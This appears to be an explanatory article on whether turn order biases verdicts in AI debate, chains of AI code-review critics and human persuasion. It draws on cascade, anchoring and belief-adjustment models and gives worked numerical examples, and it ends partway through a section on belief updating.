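# Turn order in AI debate and review: does the last speaker decide the verdict?

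## What is a late-speaker advantage, and how can it be measured?

When people or AI systems give their views one after another before a decision, the speaking order can change the decision. A view has a late-speaker advantage if voicing it late makes it more likely to become the verdict, all else equal, and a first-speaker advantage if voicing it first does. The issue comes up in courtrooms, in committee meetings, and among AI systems that check one another's work before a person relies on it.

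In a code review, for example, three AI critics might assess a change to a website's login system in a fixed order, each reading the change and any earlier reviews. The first warns that the change removes a check on expired sessions, so a thief could keep using a stolen login. The second repeats the warning in milder words. The third points to another check elsewhere in the code that seems to cover the gap, and recommends approval. The system approves the change, but we can't tell from a single run whether the third critic's view won because it had the best argument or because it spoke last.

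### Agents, critics, debaters and judges

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a text called the prompt. An agent is a language model with added capabilities, which *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) lists as planning, tool use, and memory that lasts from one step to the next. A critic is an agent that assesses a piece of work or another agent's assessment. A debater argues for an answer and responds to other debaters. A judge is a human or model that hears the speakers and gives the verdict, but is not a speaker.

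In multi-agent debate, several agents exchange answers and reasons, may revise them, and end with one combined answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) exclude one-way feedback from the term in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies. By their definition, the three critics above are not debating, because none of them can reply.

Developers use critics largely because people can no longer read everything that AI systems write. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI runs on every code change its engineers propose. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Part of their argument is that finding a flaw in a finished change usually takes much less computation than writing a correct one. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz says the wider aim,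 known as scalable oversight, is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel rather than in a chain, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A person then decides whether to approve the change.

Debate is a proposed method for answering questions that are too hard for the judge alone. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

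An example from Irving and colleagues shows why turn order might matter. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening at any of these points might well side with whoever had just spoken. Irving and colleagues want the exchange to continue until the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. They write that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the very end, and that one can check this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. They also note that the first and second players are in different positions, which could help or hurt whoever moves first.

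### What "order" can mean

The word covers three things that experiments often change together.

One part of turn order is time, meaning which critic writes first. Time alone has no effect on a language model, so if two agents assess the same code without seeing each other's work, it doesn't matter which runs first.

Another is what each agent has already read. In the example, the third critic had two reviews to read and the first had none. Reading other reviews can lead a critic to adopt their views (conformity) or give it something to rebut. An agent that speaks more than once also reads its own earlier statements, and may keep repeating the same view (inertia).

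The last of these is position in the prompt, meaning where a view appears in the text the judge model reads, regardless of the order in which the agents wrote. Readers and listeners may give extra weight to the earliest material (primacy) or the latest (recency). If someone shuffles three independent reviews and pastes them into the judge's prompt, one still comes last, even though its author hadn't read the others and may not have written last.

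Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, distinguish rearranging finished viewpoints in a prompt from changing the speaking order in a debate. Rearranging the viewpoints leaves their content unchanged, but changing the speaking order changes the conversation because each agent responds to what it has read. They therefore describe the difference between debates in mirrored orders as a total effect, which includes any changes the new order caused in what the agents wrote. To isolate the effect of position in the prompt, an experimenter has to keep the texts fixed and change only their positions. To isolate the effect of reading, the experimenter has to keep the positions fixed and vary what each agent sees before it writes.

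In a sequential debate protocol, each participant sees what others said earlier in the same round before speaking. In a simultaneous protocol, all participants write without seeing the others' contributions to that round, though they may read them before the next one. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) uses the terms "one-by-one" and "simultaneous-talk" for these protocols, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses "round-robin" and "synchronous". Motger and colleagues count 42% of 151 debate designs as sequential, 47% as simultaneous and 8% as mixtures, and they remark that researchers rarely control agent order as an experimental variable.

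A simultaneous protocol stops agents from reading each other's contributions within a round, but position in the prompt can still have an effect because the agents or the judge must later read the contributions in some order.

### How a verdict comes out

The verdict rule is the method for reaching the final decision. Suppose each critic scores the safety of the code change from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more means approval. The table shows what happens to the same three scores in two different orders.

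| Verdict rule | Scores 2, 6, 6 | Scores 6, 6, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last speaker: the final critic's view is the verdict | Approve | Reject |
| Vote: each critic counts once | Approve, 2 to 1 | Approve, 2 to 1 |
| Average: the mean score decides | Reject, at 4.7 | Reject, at 4.7 |
| Judge: someone else reads the reviews and decides | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge, and may change |

Kaesberg and colleagues also test variants with consensus rules, in which the agents discuss until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree on an answer.

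The rule for reaching a verdict limits how speaking order can affect it. A vote or an average gives every contribution the same weight regardless of position, so order can affect the result only by changing what the critics write. A judge can also be influenced by the order in which the reviews appear on the page. Under the last-speaker rule, the final critic's words are the verdict, so the last speaker wins by definition. A more useful test is whether the verdict matches the view that critic would have given alone. If the critic defers to the earlier reviews, an early view has prevailed, even though the last speaker announced it.

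### Why counting wins is not enough

Suppose that agents A and B disagree about 100 cases, A always speaks last, and A's view prevails in 80 of them. This result doesn't establish a large late-speaker advantage, because A may be the better debater, or may have had the right answer more often, and then it would have won most cases from any position.

An order swap addresses this by rerunning the same cases with the speaking positions exchanged. Suppose A now speaks first and still wins 60 of the 100 cases.

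| | A's view prevails | B's view prevails |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks last | 80 | 20 |
| A speaks first, B last | 60 | 40 |

A's win rate over both orders is (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%, which reflects how strong A is against B. The last speaker's win rate is the average of A's 80 wins in the top row and B's 40 in the bottom row: (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. Parity is 50%, so the late-speaker advantage is 10 percentage points, much less than the original 80% suggested. If the experimenter had run only the second order, the last speaker would have won 40% of the time, and the same two agents would have seemed to show a *first*-speaker advantage.

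Let L be the share of cases that A wins when speaking last, and F the share that A wins when speaking first. With the swap, the last speaker's win rate is (L + 1 − F) / 2, or 1/2 + (L − F) / 2. The swap works because, if order makes no difference, L equals F and the rate is exactly one half, even if one side wins far more often than the other.

Results from one pair of agents are not enough to tell whether going last helps agents in general. In the example, A gains 20 points from going last, and B must gain the same, because every case that one wins the other loses. The figures fit two explanations equally well: going last helps everyone, or A happens to be good at rebuttal. Only further pairings can separate them. A very uneven match also hides the effect, because when one agent wins every case from either position, changing the order does not change the verdict. Three critics can speak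 in six possible orders, and if all three hold different views, parity is one third.

The averages also conceal how many individual verdicts depend on order. In the example, the winner could have changed with the order in anywhere from 20 to 60 of the 100 cases. At the low end, 20 cases went to the last speaker both times and none went to the first speaker both times. At the high end, 40 went to the last speaker both times and 20 to the first, and these partly cancel in the average. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects for model judges that compare finished texts. A judge that prefers the same text in both orders is consistent, one that picks the first slot twice shows primacy, and one that picks the second slot twice shows recency. The paper points out that a verdict which changes with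 the order must be wrong in at least one of the two, even if nobody knows which. With live speakers, one of the two verdicts is still wrong if the question has a single right answer, but the judge heard different arguments each time and may have weighed both sets sensibly.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use a similar pair of measures. Position bias is how far one slot's win rate over both orders is from 50% (10 points in the example), and position flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. They also explain that rerunning the same order is no substitute for swapping it, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every rerun and still be maximally biased.

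Repeated runs are still necessary because a language model can return different verdicts on identical input, so some changes after a swap will be chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each comparison to the same judge 50 times to measure this instability, but the order of the two responses varied at random between runs, so the measure may include position effects as well as chance. Repeating each order separately gives a cleaner baseline, because it shows whether verdicts differ more between orders than within them. The margin of error also depends on the number of cases. If the two sets of 100 runs in the example are independent, the 95% margin of error on the last speaker's 60% is about 6 points either way. With ten cases per order, it would be about 20 points, and the same result would be very weak evidence of a last-speaker advantage.

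According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), Zheng and colleagues introduced the swap for model judges in 2023 to correct for order effects. The evaluator asks the judge twice, switching the order of the candidates, and records a tie if the answers conflict. To measure the order effect, the evaluator has to keep those conflicting answers and count how many favored the first position and how many the second.

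### Influence, accuracy and dominance

So far, "prevails" has meant only that a view became the verdict, which is a matter of influence. Xu and colleagues measure influence separately from accuracy, which is whether the verdict is right. To measure influence, they first record the answer each side gives on its own before the debate. They then keep only the questions on which the sides disagreed and the debate ended on one of those two answers, and compute how often each side's answer won. The pre-debate answers matter because anything an agent writes after reading the others may already be influenced by them.

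An agent's influence on the verdict and the accuracy of the verdicts do not always change together. Suppose that moving A to last place changes the verdict from B's view to A's in 20 of the 100 cases, and that exactly one of the two agents is right in each case. Accuracy rises by 20 points if A was right in all 20, falls by 20 points if A was wrong in all of them, and stays the same if A was right in ten. A's influence grows by the same amount in all three situations. A late-speaker advantage therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy, and a designer could even use it to improve accuracy by letting the most reliable agent speak last.

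A last speaker can have an advantage without dominating. One who wins 60% of evenly matched disagreements has an edge but still loses 40% of them. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure domination by how concentrated influence is. They estimate each agent's share of influence from how often others move towards its earlier position, then compute a score that is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when a single agent has all the influence. (They divide the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, by its maximum and subtract the result from 1.) Shares of 60% and 40% would score about 0.03, while shares of 95% and 5% would score about 0.71. There is no natural cut-off between an edge and dominance, but the claim that the last speaker decides the verdict needs different evidence from the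 claim that the last speaker has an edge.

Experiments on people and on AI agents are relevant to both claims. The AI experiments conflict, since the last view prevails in some and the first in others. The question is whether a view gains from coming last when the speakers are equally able, by how much, and under which protocols and verdict rules.

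## Why should the order of speaking matter at all?

The order of speaking wouldn't matter to an ideal listener, who would revise beliefs by Bayes' rule. This standard method multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a code change is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and three critics each judge it correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A report of "unsafe" multiplies the odds that the change is unsafe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a report of "safe" multiplies them by 3/7. Two reports of "unsafe" and one of "safe" give odds of 7/3, a 70% chance that the change is unsafe. The product is the same in any order, so it makes no difference when the dissenting critic spoke. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) does the same calculation in logarithms, where each report shifts the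 belief up or down by a fixed amount and two opposing reports of equal quality cancel exactly.

The order of speaking can matter when the listener doesn't know how reliable each report is, when they don't count each piece of evidence exactly once, or when the reports themselves change with the order. Which speaker gains depends on which of these happens.

Language models mostly fail as ideal listeners. When they played jurors in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates fell sharply if weak evidence followed strong evidence, and order still mattered when they were instructed to update by Bayes' rule. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), an item of evidence shifted four models' stated beliefs more when it came before nine neutral filler items than when it came later in the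 list. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that follows Bayes' rule, as a control. It reached the same final state from the same observations in every order, but the language model did not.

The extent of the failure can depend on the model, its tools and its training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more coherently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a prompt, but that they could already handle complex updates with suitable tools. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), reordering the evidence had no significant effect on the beliefs that researchers decoded from the internals of two fine-tuned models.

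All of this concerns one reader and a fixed set of evidence, as does the belief-adjustment model in psychology. Order can matter for other reasons when the evidence comes from speakers who listen to one another.

### Averaging with the last statement

Suppose four critics each have a safety score in mind, and each announces the midpoint between the last announced score and their own. The first announces x₁. The second announces half of x₁ plus half of x₂. The third halves that mixture and adds half of x₃, and the fourth does the same again, which gives

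x₁/8 + x₂/8 + x₃/4 + x₄/2.

If the last announcement is the verdict, the fourth critic has half the influence and the first has an eighth. Suppose three critics favour a score of 8 and one favours 2. The verdict is 7.25 if the dissenter speaks first and 5 if the dissenter speaks last. Equal weighting would give 6.5 in either case.

The late-speaker advantage here depends entirely on the verdict rule. If the announcements stay the same but the verdict is the average of all four, the advantage moves to the first speaker. The first critic's view is in all four announcements, while the fourth critic's is in only one, so the critics' weights, in speaking order, become 47%, 22%, 19% and 12.5%.

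The mistake in both cases is failing to count each view once. The fourth critic treats the previous announcement as one opinion, although it already combines three. For all four critics to have equal weight, the third would have to move the announced score a third of the way towards their own view, and the fourth only a quarter. AI agents could do the same if each knew how many views the current score combined, or could read all the original ones. An agent that receives only a running summary to revise cannot make this correction.

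### Information cascades

The order of speaking can change the verdict even when every speaker follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because each hears the others' conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The best-known model of this is in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

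People choose one at a time between two options, which are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person has a private signal, a piece of information that nobody else sees, which points to the right option 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The first person, with no earlier choices to consider, follows their own signal. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person has no reason to prefer either option. We assume for now that people in this position follow their own signal.

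Now suppose the first two people both chose A and the third person's signal is B. The third can infer that both had signals for A. The odds for A are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, so A is still 70% likely, and the third person should choose A despite their own signal. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same calculation, as does everyone after them. This is called an information cascade. Each person from the third onward is right to ignore their own signal, so the group never learns what those signals were.

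If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the process restarts with the third person. This happens with probability 0.42. The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

Adding speakers to a cascade doesn't make it more accurate. A line of a thousand people does about as well as five people voting independently with the same 70% signals, who would be wrong about 16% of the time. An independent vote of 21 people would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

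Early speakers have the advantage. In a long line of speakers, the verdict matches the first speaker's private signal 79% of the time, and the second speaker's equally often. It matches a late speaker's signal only 64% of the time, and only because the verdict and the signal each tend to be right.

The error rate depends on what people do when they are torn. Bikhchandani and colleagues let them flip a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 16% to about 25%. If they always deferred to the previous speaker instead, everyone would copy the first speaker, and the group would be wrong 30% of the time, no better than one person alone.

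Small differences in accuracy matter too. If the first speaker is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second speaker defers to the first, and so does everyone after them. If the first speaker is right only 69% of the time, the second uses their own signal, which leaves everyone from the third speaker onwards better off. A much better informed late speaker can also break a cascade, and their view may then prevail.

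Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a line in which people see all the earlier signals. The two lines behave identically until a cascade starts. After that, signals keep accumulating in the second line even if nobody acts on them, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's choice. In a chain of AI critics, the first line corresponds to passing on only a verdict, such as "reject", and the second to passing on the test result that led to it.

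#### Could AI agents form a cascade?

AI agents can easily meet the condition of choosing in sequence, but they may not have private information. Three copies of one model with the same prompt and the same code each have little information that the others lack, and their errors are probably similar. A later copy that treats two earlier verdicts as independent evidence will give them too much weight. When agents use different models, run different tests or read different documents, a cascade can discard information that only some of them have.

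*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine language models a version of the task. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. The experimenters estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where a weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule.

| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on each adviser | Chose private clue when evidence cancelled |
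|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | about 1.55 | 40% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models leaned on the advisers most when all the sources were barely better than chance. Describing the advisers as human or AI in the prompt made no difference. The last column suggests that models torn between two answers behave more like people who flip a coin than people who stick to their own signal, which would put the error rate in a chain nearer 25% than 16%. But accuracy and subject matter changed together, so something about legal questions could explain the result just as well as uncertainty. The advisers' decisions were also scripted, so the experiment measured the models' readiness to join a cascade, not an actual cascade.

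In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents from 13 models choose among 48 newly generated songs, one agent after another. Each agent read the titles, then the lyrics of four songs, and recommended the ones it liked. In some runs, each agent also saw how many recommendations every song had already received. A separate population chose without these counts, to measure each song's appeal. When agents saw the counts and the titles were in random order, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did in 12 of the 13 models. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, this held for all 13.

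When the order was random, the agents' recommendations drifted about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's choices did in a classic experiment, and four times as far when the order followed popularity. The comparison with people is loose because they listened to music and downloaded it. The agents also saw only counts, not reasons, and a song has no correct rating. Still, the agents were also compared with an independent population of the same model, so this is good evidence that early choices can steer a long line of agents.

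Papers disagree somewhat about whether better models are less prone to this. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher scores on a general capability index, and less in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that cascades get stronger as models get larger. It reports over 99.9% agreement and almost no error correction among agents built on large models, compared with roughly 90% agreement and 20% correction for small ones, and concludes that the first agent's decision passes down the line unchanged. High agreement is weak evidence for that, because copies of a good model might agree without reading each other's answers. The song experiment has an independent baseline, which makes it possible to distinguish copying from independent agreement, so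 its result deserves more weight.

### Who should speak first?

If early speakers silence later ones, it seems sensible for the people who know least to speak first. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this, and the practice is old. In capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the junior judges gave their opinions first. Ottaviani and Sørensen asked whether this order is best for a committee of experts who want to look competent.

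In their model, each expert has a private signal and speaks once, making one of two claims without being able to prove it. Everyone knows how accurate each expert is on average, but the experts know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Their reputations rise or fall when the truth comes out. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong existing belief concludes that the signal is probably wrong and says what everyone expects. An expert who is right with probability r speaks honestly only while the shared belief lies between 1 − r and r, or between 30% and 70% for an expert who is 70% accurate. Outside that range, listeners learn nothing from the statement.

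Experts who cared only about being right would say exactly what experts concerned about their reputations say, so the model also applies to AI agents, which have no careers to protect. A critic rewarded in training for matching the correct verdict has the same incentive to agree with a confident consensus.

Starting with the least expert member works for two experts, but it can fail with four. Take A, B, C and D, with accuracies of 62.5%, 64%, 74% and 83%. A signal for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 5/3, 9/5, 25/9 and 5 respectively, and a signal for "no" divides them by the same factor. Suppose A, B and C have signals for "yes" and D has a signal for "no". Pooling all four gives odds of 5/3 in favour of "yes".

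If they speak in the order A, B, C, D, the first two bring the odds to 3, a belief of 75%. That is just above C's accuracy, so C would say yes whatever the signal, and the others learn nothing from it. D then says no, the odds fall to 3/5, and the committee decides no, which is wrong given what its members know. If C and D change places, D first brings the odds down to 3/5. C's yes is now credible and raises the odds to 5/3, so the committee decides yes. In the first order, the last speaker wins because the first two had enough influence to make C follow the consensus.

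Ottaviani and Sørensen propose that members speak from least to most expert, except that anyone who would merely conform speaks last. This recovers the best decision if only one person has to be moved. For some committees of five or more, no order works. If the three weakest members together outweigh the two strongest, everyone will conform once the first two speakers agree, even when the other three all know better. Making one member more accurate can also worsen the committee's decisions, because another member may then conform instead of giving their own view.

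A simultaneous protocol avoids the problem when the committee starts from an even belief, because every expert then speaks honestly. It does worse when one answer starts out much more likely, as in code review, where most changes may be fine. Suppose 80% of changes are safe and two critics are right 70% and 85% of the time. If they write separately, the weaker critic will always say "safe", because a warning from someone who is right 70% of the time isn't enough to overturn an 80% expectation of safety. But if the stronger critic speaks first and says "unsafe", the belief in safety drops to 41%, and the weaker critic's honest opinion can then decide the verdict, so the more expert critic should go first here.

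AI critics could meet most of these assumptions. A developer can measure each critic's accuracy on past cases and share the results with the other critics. The assumption that nobody can prove anything is less realistic, since a critic can often name the faulty line or supply a test that fails. A critic with such proof has no reason to withhold it, however confident the earlier critics were.

### Anchoring among peers

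In the models so far, each speaker has one turn. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group that talks until it agrees on an estimate of a number. One member announces their current estimate, and everyone else immediately moves halfway towards it. Then a second member announces their estimate, which has already moved towards the first, and so on through the group, for as many rounds as agreement takes. In the basic version, all members regard each other as equally reliable.

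Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that the group always converges, and that each speaker's original view counts for more than that of anyone who speaks later. After the first announcement, the second speaker is in the same position the first speaker was in, except that half of their original view is already gone. That view therefore ends up with half the weight of the first speaker's, the third speaker's with half the weight of the second's, and so on. For four members, the weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The first speaker's view gets more than half of the total weight in a group of any size.

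This is roughly the reverse of the running average, although both procedures use midpoints.

| Procedure with four speakers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each speaker averages with the last statement; the final statement is the verdict | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Same statements; their average is the verdict | 47% | 22% | 19% | 12.5% |
| Everyone moves halfway after every statement, until they agree | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |

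The fourth speaker in the running average hasn't changed their opinion before their turn and gives it half the weight, but in the anchoring model they have already revised it three times, so their original view makes up only an eighth of what they announce.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also simulated groups with unequal members, who ignore people they consider much less reliable and adopt the views of those they consider much more reliable. A member with a reliability of 0.85, among others at 0.75 and 0.4, had much more influence when speaking first than in the middle or last. The effect appeared even when the first speaker had a reliability of 0.6 and everyone else had 0.9. However, they found no established empirical evidence of this kind of anchoring in real groups, and they note that the last speaker may also have a large influence, but studying that would require a different model.

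In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy compared speaking first with other sources of influence in simulated groups of 3 to 99 members ranking three options. Each member moved towards every announced ranking by an amount that depended on the speaker's randomly drawn social weight. A majority vote on each pair of options then determined the group's ranking. Speaking first brought that ranking 21.7 points closer to the speaker's original one, on a scale where 100 is the greatest possible distance, while having the highest social weight brought it only 2.4 points closer.

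Social weight did matter more than speaking first in groups of three, where the member with the most weight ended closest to the group's ranking (or tied for closest) in 64% of runs, against 54% for the first speaker. That advantage quickly disappeared in larger groups. The advantage of speaking early also shrank quickly with each later position. In groups of 51, it was 21.7 points over the last speaker for the first speaker, 10.5 for the second, 4.8 for the third and 1.5 for the fourth, with no advantage from the fifth onward.

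The simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues show that a strong first-speaker advantage can arise even when agents have no preference for early information. It is enough that agents update after each statement and don't track who influenced whom. The second and third speakers' opinions already reflect the first speaker's, but the agents respond to that view each time as if it were new. A listener following Bayes' rule would discount the repetition. Rafiee Rad and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the agents as fully rational and conclude that anchoring comes from the structure of deliberation, not from anyone's mistakes. "Rational" here means that an agent who changes opinion makes the smallest change consistent with the weights, which doesn't account for where an announced opinion came from.

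The effect also shrinks if agents are stubborn. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues made every agent weight its own opinion at least as heavily as the speaker's, the benefit of going first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7. Stubbornness in AI agents should therefore weaken anchoring. Whether the model fits AI agents at all depends on the protocol, because they read the transcript when their turn comes instead of revising their opinions while others talk. Agents that have to restate their answer after every message come close to the model, but an agent that writes down its answer before reading anything is more like the fourth speaker in the running average.

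### The right of reply

Debaters respond to what has already been said, so the last speaker can rebut everyone else without being rebutted. Many lawyers and competitive debaters consider this an advantage. In Public Forum, an American school debate format, teams flip a coin over the speaking order. *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (Rostrum, 2012) reports a common belief among these teams that whoever speaks last "has all of the power", and calls it about half true. In *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, Kerzetski (2020) asked the committee that drafts US court rules to abolish the prosecution's final rebuttal so that the defence would speak last. These beliefs show what participants want, but they are not evidence of how speaking order affects verdicts.

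An argument that the opponent had no chance to answer shouldn't sway a careful listener much. Suppose 70% of the claims that debaters make are true, and an opponent who can reply exposes two thirds of the false ones. A claim that survives a reply is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% likely to be true. A closing claim, which gets no reply, is only 70% likely to be true, or less if debaters make more false claims when they know that no reply is coming. The last speaker gains if the listener assumes the opponent had no answer to the final claim, and so overrates it by 17.5 percentage points.

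Speaking last may be an advantage even when the listener makes no such error. In *The First and Last Word in Debates*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) modelled a trial in which one side presents witnesses, the other responds, and a fully rational judge decides without knowing which witnesses each side held back. When both sides have the same witnesses available, neither ever prefers to go first, and sometimes they prefer to go second. The second side can present any witness the first left out, so the first side can't do better than it would if all the evidence came out. The second side can also benefit from evidence it never uses, because the possibility of a damaging reply constrains the first side.

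When the sides have different witnesses, going first can be better. The judge knows that a side going second will choose the best response in each case, so a choice that helps in one case can make the judge more suspicious of the same choice in another. Going first limits a side's freedom to adapt to each case, which can leave it better off on average, as a public commitment can. Uncertainty about the opponent's evidence may therefore be a reason to go first rather than wait.

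Whether the exchange has a fixed length also matters. In the jury model of *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition*, jurors with different leanings take turns proposing a verdict, and delay leaves them worse off. With a fixed number of rounds, the juror who proposes last has the advantage if the jurors' biases outweigh their impatience, and the juror who proposes first has it if impatience is stronger. With no fixed end, the juror who proposes first always has the advantage.

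Two AI debaters who have read the same document are close to D'Agostino and Seidmann's case of shared evidence, which favours the second speaker if it favours anyone. Debaters who each search for their own sources are closer to the other case. The model fits AI debate imperfectly because it includes only witnesses and no speeches, while AI debaters can also win or lose by how well they argue. The last critic in a one-way chain has an even stronger position than a debater. In the login example, the third critic recommended approval because another check seemed to cover the gap. The first critic might have shown that an attacker can bypass that check, but it had already used its only turn.

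## When one person hears both sides, which side does the order favour?

The simplest test of speaking order has one listener, such as a juror, who hears both sides and decides alone. In 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund gave students written arguments for and against several disputed propositions, and found that the side they read first changed their opinions more. He called this the law of primacy in persuasion. Harvey Cromwell got the opposite result in 1950, when students listened to opposing speeches and the second speech influenced them more.

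Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale examined the conflict in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to Smith, in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, quote a 1967 review that listed only "an assortment of miscellaneous variables", some tending to produce primacy and others recency. Lund's result was real, but it does not hold in every case.

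### How delays change the outcome

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had already identified one of these variables in 1959. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one long block and all the defendant's in another. People heard the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their judgment either immediately after the second block or a week later.

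| Gap between the two sides | Wait before judgment | Side with the advantage | Strength of first and second side in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither | 100 and 100 |
| None | One week | First | 40 and 30 |
| One week | None | Second | 40 and 100 |
| One week | One week | Neither | 40 and 40 |

Miller and Campbell explained this pattern with the forgetting curve, the finding that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly. The last column of the table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose each side's case has a strength of 100 when fresh and fades to 40 within a week. Suppose also that hearing one case makes it harder to absorb another straight afterwards, so a second case heard with no gap fades to 30 instead.

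If people hear both sides together and judge immediately, both cases are fresh and neither has an advantage. If they judge a week later, only the lasting part of each case remains, and the first side's is larger. If a week separates the two sides and people judge right after the second, the first case has faded while the second is fresh, so the second side wins easily. If a week separates the sides and another week passes before judgment, both cases have faded, and the gap between them has prevented interference.

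The explanation is less certain than the results. Smith notes that later data supported it only in part, and that how much people remember of a message poorly predicts how far it persuades them. The delays still matter in practice. In a long trial, the first side's evidence may be days old when the last speaker finishes, which resembles the condition that favoured the second side. A person who reads two short arguments in one sitting and decides at once is in the condition where Miller and Campbell found no advantage.

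### Updating after every item

Recency can also appear with no delay at all. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in its best-known form in 1992, explains how. The listener starts with a belief, adjusts it after an item of evidence, and uses the adjusted belief as the starting point for the next item. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, the rule is

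Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ · s(xₖ).

Here Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the strength of the item, from −1 for strong evidence against the claim to +1 for strong evidence in favour. The weight wₖ is α · Sₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and β · (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in favour, where α and β are the listener's sensitivity to each kind.

These weights produce a contrast effect. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), the stronger the current belief, the more negative information reduces it and the less positive information adds to it. The side that speaks second therefore benefits from the first side's success, because opposing evidence lowers a belief more after the first side has raised it.

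Suppose a juror starts at 0.5 on the question of guilt, α and β are both 1, and the prosecution and defence have equally strong cases of +0.6 and −0.6. If the prosecution goes first, the juror's belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.8, and then the defence lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.32. If the defence goes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

| Order | Start | After the first side | After the second side |
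|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, then defence | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Defence, then prosecution | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The same evidence leaves the juror leaning towards acquittal in one order and conviction in the other. A juror who followed Bayes' rule would end at 0.5 in either order.

The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. With α and β at 1, the gap always equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the juror believed at the start. The model therefore predicts more recency when the two sides have stronger cases. It also predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a test that supports the first prediction. Recency appeared with conflicting evidence and was greater when the items were further apart in strength. It persisted even after training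 meant to help people understand the task.

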